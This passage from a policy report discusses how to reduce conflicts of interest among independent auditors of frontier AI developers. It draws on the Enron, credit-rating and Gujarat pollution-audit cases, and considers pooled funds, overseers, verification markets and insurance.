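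Penalties for omission also have a drawback. A fixed fine for every missing item would burden small non-profits most. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors usually have far less money than developers and may turn down the riskiest work if they fear lawsuits. A rule could waive the fine for anyone who corrects an omission within, say, 30 days of noticing it, and keep heavy penalties for deliberate concealment.

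Standard contracts would address the kind of confidentiality terms that kept Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's funding. Evaluators now negotiate separate, confidential terms with each developer, and Brundage and colleagues report that some assessments don't disclose who carried them out. They accept that the scope of an audit may have to stay private, but want the public to know who did it, when, why and how. A standard clause could let every evaluator name its funder from the start.

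Brundage and colleagues also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund watchdogs that would check and report, at least quarterly, on whether published assessments meet the AEF-1 standard. A watchdog that took money from AI companies would have its own conflict of interest, so it would need to appear in the register too.

Disclosure is worth requiring because some people give up an avoidable conflict when they have to disclose it, and because nobody can enforce a ban on shareholdings without knowing who owns shares. But readers often make poor use of disclosures, as the experiments with coin jars and journal reviewers found, which is a good reason to add other safeguards.

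### Barring some ties

The collapse of Enron is the standard argument for banning certain ties outright. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the company. Koivula and Tlaie write that when signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them to avoid upsetting a valuable client. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act later restricted which other services auditors could sell to the companies they audit.

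Andersen wanted to keep Enron's audit as well as its consulting work, so Enron's collapse doesn't prove that the consulting fees caused Andersen's failure. Even an auditor who sells nothing else can become lenient through a series of small concessions. A ban on consulting would have removed only one of the reasons for leniency.

Brundage and colleagues recommend bans or limits on several ties, but make allowances for the small number of experts in AI.

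| Tie | Recommendation | Allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Lead auditors should hold no direct equity in the company they audit, and should disclose indirect conflicts | Other team members may own shares if they disclose them |
| Job moves | Cooling-off periods should apply in both directions between auditors and audited companies | A recent employee of the company may do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor, but not lead the audit |
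| Other services | Auditors should keep audits strictly separate from work such as consulting | They should justify any exception and disclose it prominently |
| Reliance on one client | No single client should provide a material share of an audit firm's revenue | The usual benchmark of 10% or 15% of annual fees may be too low for frontier AI |
| Payment for results | Payment should never depend on the findings | None |

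The conditions become stricter as readers need more confidence in the audit. For a basic audit, which Brundage and colleagues estimate could cost $300,000 to $600,000, ordinary conflict disclosures would be enough. A deeper audit costing $1 million or more would require cooling-off periods, several sources of revenue and published terms. Brundage and colleagues do not say how long the cooling-off periods should last. At the next level, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

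Strict bars could leave too few people to do the work. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation start-up Humane Intelligence, says it is "nearly impossible" to be a purely independent evaluator today.

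Suppose twelve people have the skills to study whether a developer's model deceives its users. Four own shares in the developer, three others left the company within the past year, and two more have a partner who works there. A rule barring anyone with such ties from the audit team would leave three people. If the rule applied only to the lead auditor, one of those three could lead, and the nine people with ties could still explain how the systems work or run tests that someone else had chosen.

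Bans on consulting are easier to justify because they don't disqualify any experts. Halden's staff would have the same skills after the firm gave up its billing contract. But a firm with a profitable consulting business might give up auditing instead.

A revenue limit would be harder to meet. An evaluator whose clients all paid the same amount would need at least seven clients under a 15% limit and ten under a 10% limit. Few companies develop frontier models, so an evaluator might have to find clients elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training academics as auditors, since many already have the technical skills and could use the extra income. This would make all of the bars easier to apply, because there would be more people to choose from.

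### An overseer for the auditors

A ban on owning shares has little effect if nobody checks who owns them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want governments to set up a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The body would write standards, subject to final government approval, and accredit auditors. It could fine auditors for serious violations, withdraw their accreditation or refer them for enforcement. It could also test an audit's quality by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access.

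Brundage and colleagues propose protecting the overseer's independence with varied funding and a board with many members from outside AI and auditing. Several governments could share the power to appoint and remove board members, so that no single government controlled it. The overseer could pay more than governments usually do to help it hire experts. Its staff might still want jobs at the firms they inspected, a problem that led to the leak of PCAOB inspection plans to KPMG.

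It might also be too early to inspect AI audits. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that there is no settled standard yet for what counts as sufficient testing. Without one, an inspector could struggle to tell a biased test from an unusual one. Auditors' ties would be easier to check, because contracts, payments and employment records are much the same in AI as in accounting. An overseer could start with ties and inspect the quality of tests later.

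The hardest decision would be whether to punish an evaluator that the industry could not easily replace. The policy analyst Keller Scholl notes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would remain. AI has even fewer evaluators with the right skills. An overseer would find it easier to bar individuals or suspend a firm from new work than to close the firm.

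### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could cause heavy pollution to have an environmental audit every year. Auditors visit three times, measure pollutants in air and water, and report to the factory and the state regulator. Each factory normally chooses and pays its own auditor.

Regulators, auditors and factories already knew about this conflict of interest. All three told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable, and the regulator gave most reports only a cursory review. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

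Gujarat also had several safeguards that resemble proposals for AI. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed false reports.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for 233 of 473 factories, which they selected at random. The other 240 kept the old rules. The new system had four parts:

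1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900).
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers had independent teams repeat measurements at a sample of factories in both groups. Auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit under the old rules, and about 5% under the new ones. The old system was especially bad at detecting particles in boiler smoke. Auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit, but repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it.

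Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so the difference did not come only from better auditors joining the scheme. But the reform did not eliminate false reports, and readings still clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules, mainly because they released less water pollution. The estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings count for less, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons for thinking those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. Those factories had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties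 for serious violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about one factory in ten.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They found weaker evidence on two of them. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonuses began, and auditors working under the old rules became more accurate after a surprise recheck. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. If a central fund paid auditors but didn't assign them randomly, factories could still shop for a lenient one, and even randomly assigned auditors could take bribes if nobody rechecked their work.

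AI developers would be harder to audit this way. The engineering colleges could repeat a measurement at the same outlet with the same equipment, usually within a couple of weeks. Two teams that test a model for deception may disagree because they used different methods, so paying a bonus for accuracy would require an agreed way to measure it. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year, and far fewer organisations can test frontier models in depth. Honest reports made factories clean up because the regulator could punish polluters, and a developer that faced no penalty would have less reason to respond.

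Even so, the experiment is good evidence that changing who chooses, pays and checks auditors can make them more honest. It did not test disclosure, but under the old system false reports continued even though everyone could see the conflict.

### Pooled funds and government evaluators

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI version of Gujarat's central fund. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025 they estimated that this would be between $10 million and $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would use the money to choose and pay assessors, and would rotate them after a set period. At the prices Brundage and colleagues give, $10 million could pay for up to ten of the deeper audits.

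The fund would need protection from the companies that finance it. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund, and they would include the views of both industry and civil society in its management. If companies could cut their contributions after a critical audit, the fund's managers would have the same reason to be lenient that auditors have now. A compulsory levy would address this problem better than voluntary payments.

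A pooled fund would also leave developers in control of access. METR already takes no fees from AI companies, so a new source of income would matter less to it than a rule requiring developers to admit whichever evaluator the fund selects. The fund could check evaluators' security in advance so that developers could not use confidentiality as an excuse to reject an evaluator that is critical of them.

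A government could avoid fees by doing the tests itself. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared audits in nine settings, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and finance. They found that public bodies tend to take more control where the risks are severe, the information is sensitive and claims are hard to verify. They recommend that governments take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require looking inside the model. Private auditors could examine companies' governance and security, and test models from the outside.

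Stein and colleagues did not measure whether public auditors produce better results, so their comparison is much weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees for public auditing. The UK's institute, one of the largest, reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Government testers don't have to win the developer's next contract, but they have other conflicts. They may hope to work for an AI company later or come under pressure from politicians who want a favourable result.

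### The dispute over verification markets

Some reformers want licensed private organisations to do much of a regulator's work. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic set out one version in 2023. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains that under Hadfield's proposal, developers must pay for oversight by private regulators, which governments license and hold responsible for meeting safety standards. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a voluntary scheme, in which developers who join earn a trusted signal and more legal clarity.

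Supporters of independent verification argue that legislators understand frontier models less well than the companies do, that the rules they write soon go out of date, and that competing verifiers would have a reason to develop better tests. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a member of Fathom's team, compares the idea to an independent crash test. State transparency laws make developers describe their precautions, whereas a verifier would test the product. A 2026 opinion piece in Fortune adds that drug companies do not get the final say on whether their trials justify approval.

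Scholl thinks this market would repeat the failure of the credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate how safe each bundle was. If an analyst refused to give the top rating, the bank could take its business to a more compliant agency. The agencies had government approval, as AI verifiers would, but an agency that insisted on higher standards would have lost customers immediately, while any penalty for a bad rating was years away and too small to threaten its survival.

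Research on ratings gives the comparison some support. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

Scholl also thinks buyers would do little to discipline verifiers. Someone who buys a building wants it to survive a fire, but a business that buys an AI model may prefer a verifier that asks for few safeguards, because much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. He doesn't expect penalties to be large enough either, and points out that the accountants for FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000.

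Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient verifier, but Scholl argues that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. The Gujarat experiment suggests a partial answer, because auditors there could not compete for factories but could earn more by being accurate. A licensing body could similarly give more work to AI verifiers whose findings held up when another team repeated the tests. Scholl's objection remains serious until someone can measure verifiers' accuracy well enough to do this.

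Fathom now partly agrees with its critics. It says that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and that a competitive market is better suited to its voluntary scheme for other harms. It also regards the choice between one verifier and many as an open question. A new pilot scheme in Connecticut, which lets the state approve up to five verifiers, could provide some evidence. If the state assigned verifiers to some developers at random and let others choose, it could compare how often each group's verifiers missed a problem.

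### Insurers with their own money at risk

The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a think tank, also worries about developers hiring their own verifiers. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money.

Suppose a developer must buy insurance that pays out $1 billion if its model causes a disaster. If the true chance of a disaster is 2% a year, the insurer should expect to pay $20 million a year. If a lenient auditor put the chance at 0.5%, the insurer would expect to pay only $5 million a year and could charge far too little. The developer would benefit from the lower price, but the insurer would want a more accurate auditor.

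The insurer may also pay for safety work that individual developers neglect. LawAI compares it to a company that insures a whole neighbourhood and so gains from precautions that protect many houses. Combining insurance with inspection has a precedent in Germany. After a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie describe this as the origin of Germany's TÜV inspection organisations.

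Insurers learned about boilers from many small accidents, but they have no such record for an AI catastrophe. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers can't see which models customers use, how customers use them, or whether customers' claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never built a system to verify customers' security. Even if a law gave insurers' auditors the access they need, insurers would still lack decades of claims data. Brundage and colleagues think insurance is more promising for everyday risks from using AI than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

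An insurer also can't lose more than the policy limit. In the example, it would pay $1 billion whether the disaster caused $1 billion of damage or $100 billion. An insurer that discovered an auditor's secret tie might hire someone else without telling the public.

Some supporters of this approach have ties to an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Two of Brundage's co-authors work there, and their paper describes insurers as "natural principals" for auditing. According to Fortune (2026), the company also helps fund AVERI, Brundage's institute, as do Fathom and some non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives a contact address at the company but states that the company did not fund the research. These ties don't make the argument for insurance wrong, and readers can weigh them because the people involved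 disclosed them.

### Matching reforms to causes

| Reform | Cause of non-disclosure it addresses | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard forms | Evaluators don't recognise a conflict, or nobody asks about it | Someone can still give a false answer |
| Standard contract terms | Contracts forbid disclosure | Evaluators may stay silent to keep a client |
| Public registers that both sides must complete, with penalties | Nobody checks | Friendships and other ties leave no payment record |
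| Bars on shares, consulting and recent jobs | Evaluators don't recognise a conflict, or would lose income by disclosing it | Someone still has to find hidden breaches, and bars on people shrink a small field |
| An overseer of auditors | Nobody checks | The overseer needs the same scarce experts and could develop conflicts of its own |
| A pooled fund with random assignment | Evaluators fear losing income or access | Developers still control access unless a law requires them to admit the chosen evaluator |
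| Government evaluators | Evaluators fear losing income | Staff may want jobs at AI companies or face political pressure |
| Licensed verification organisations | Nobody asks or checks, if the licence requires disclosure and inspection | Developers can still shop for a lenient verifier |
| Auditors paid by insurers | Evaluators fear losing the developer's business | Insurers may keep what they learn private, and can't yet price catastrophic risks well |
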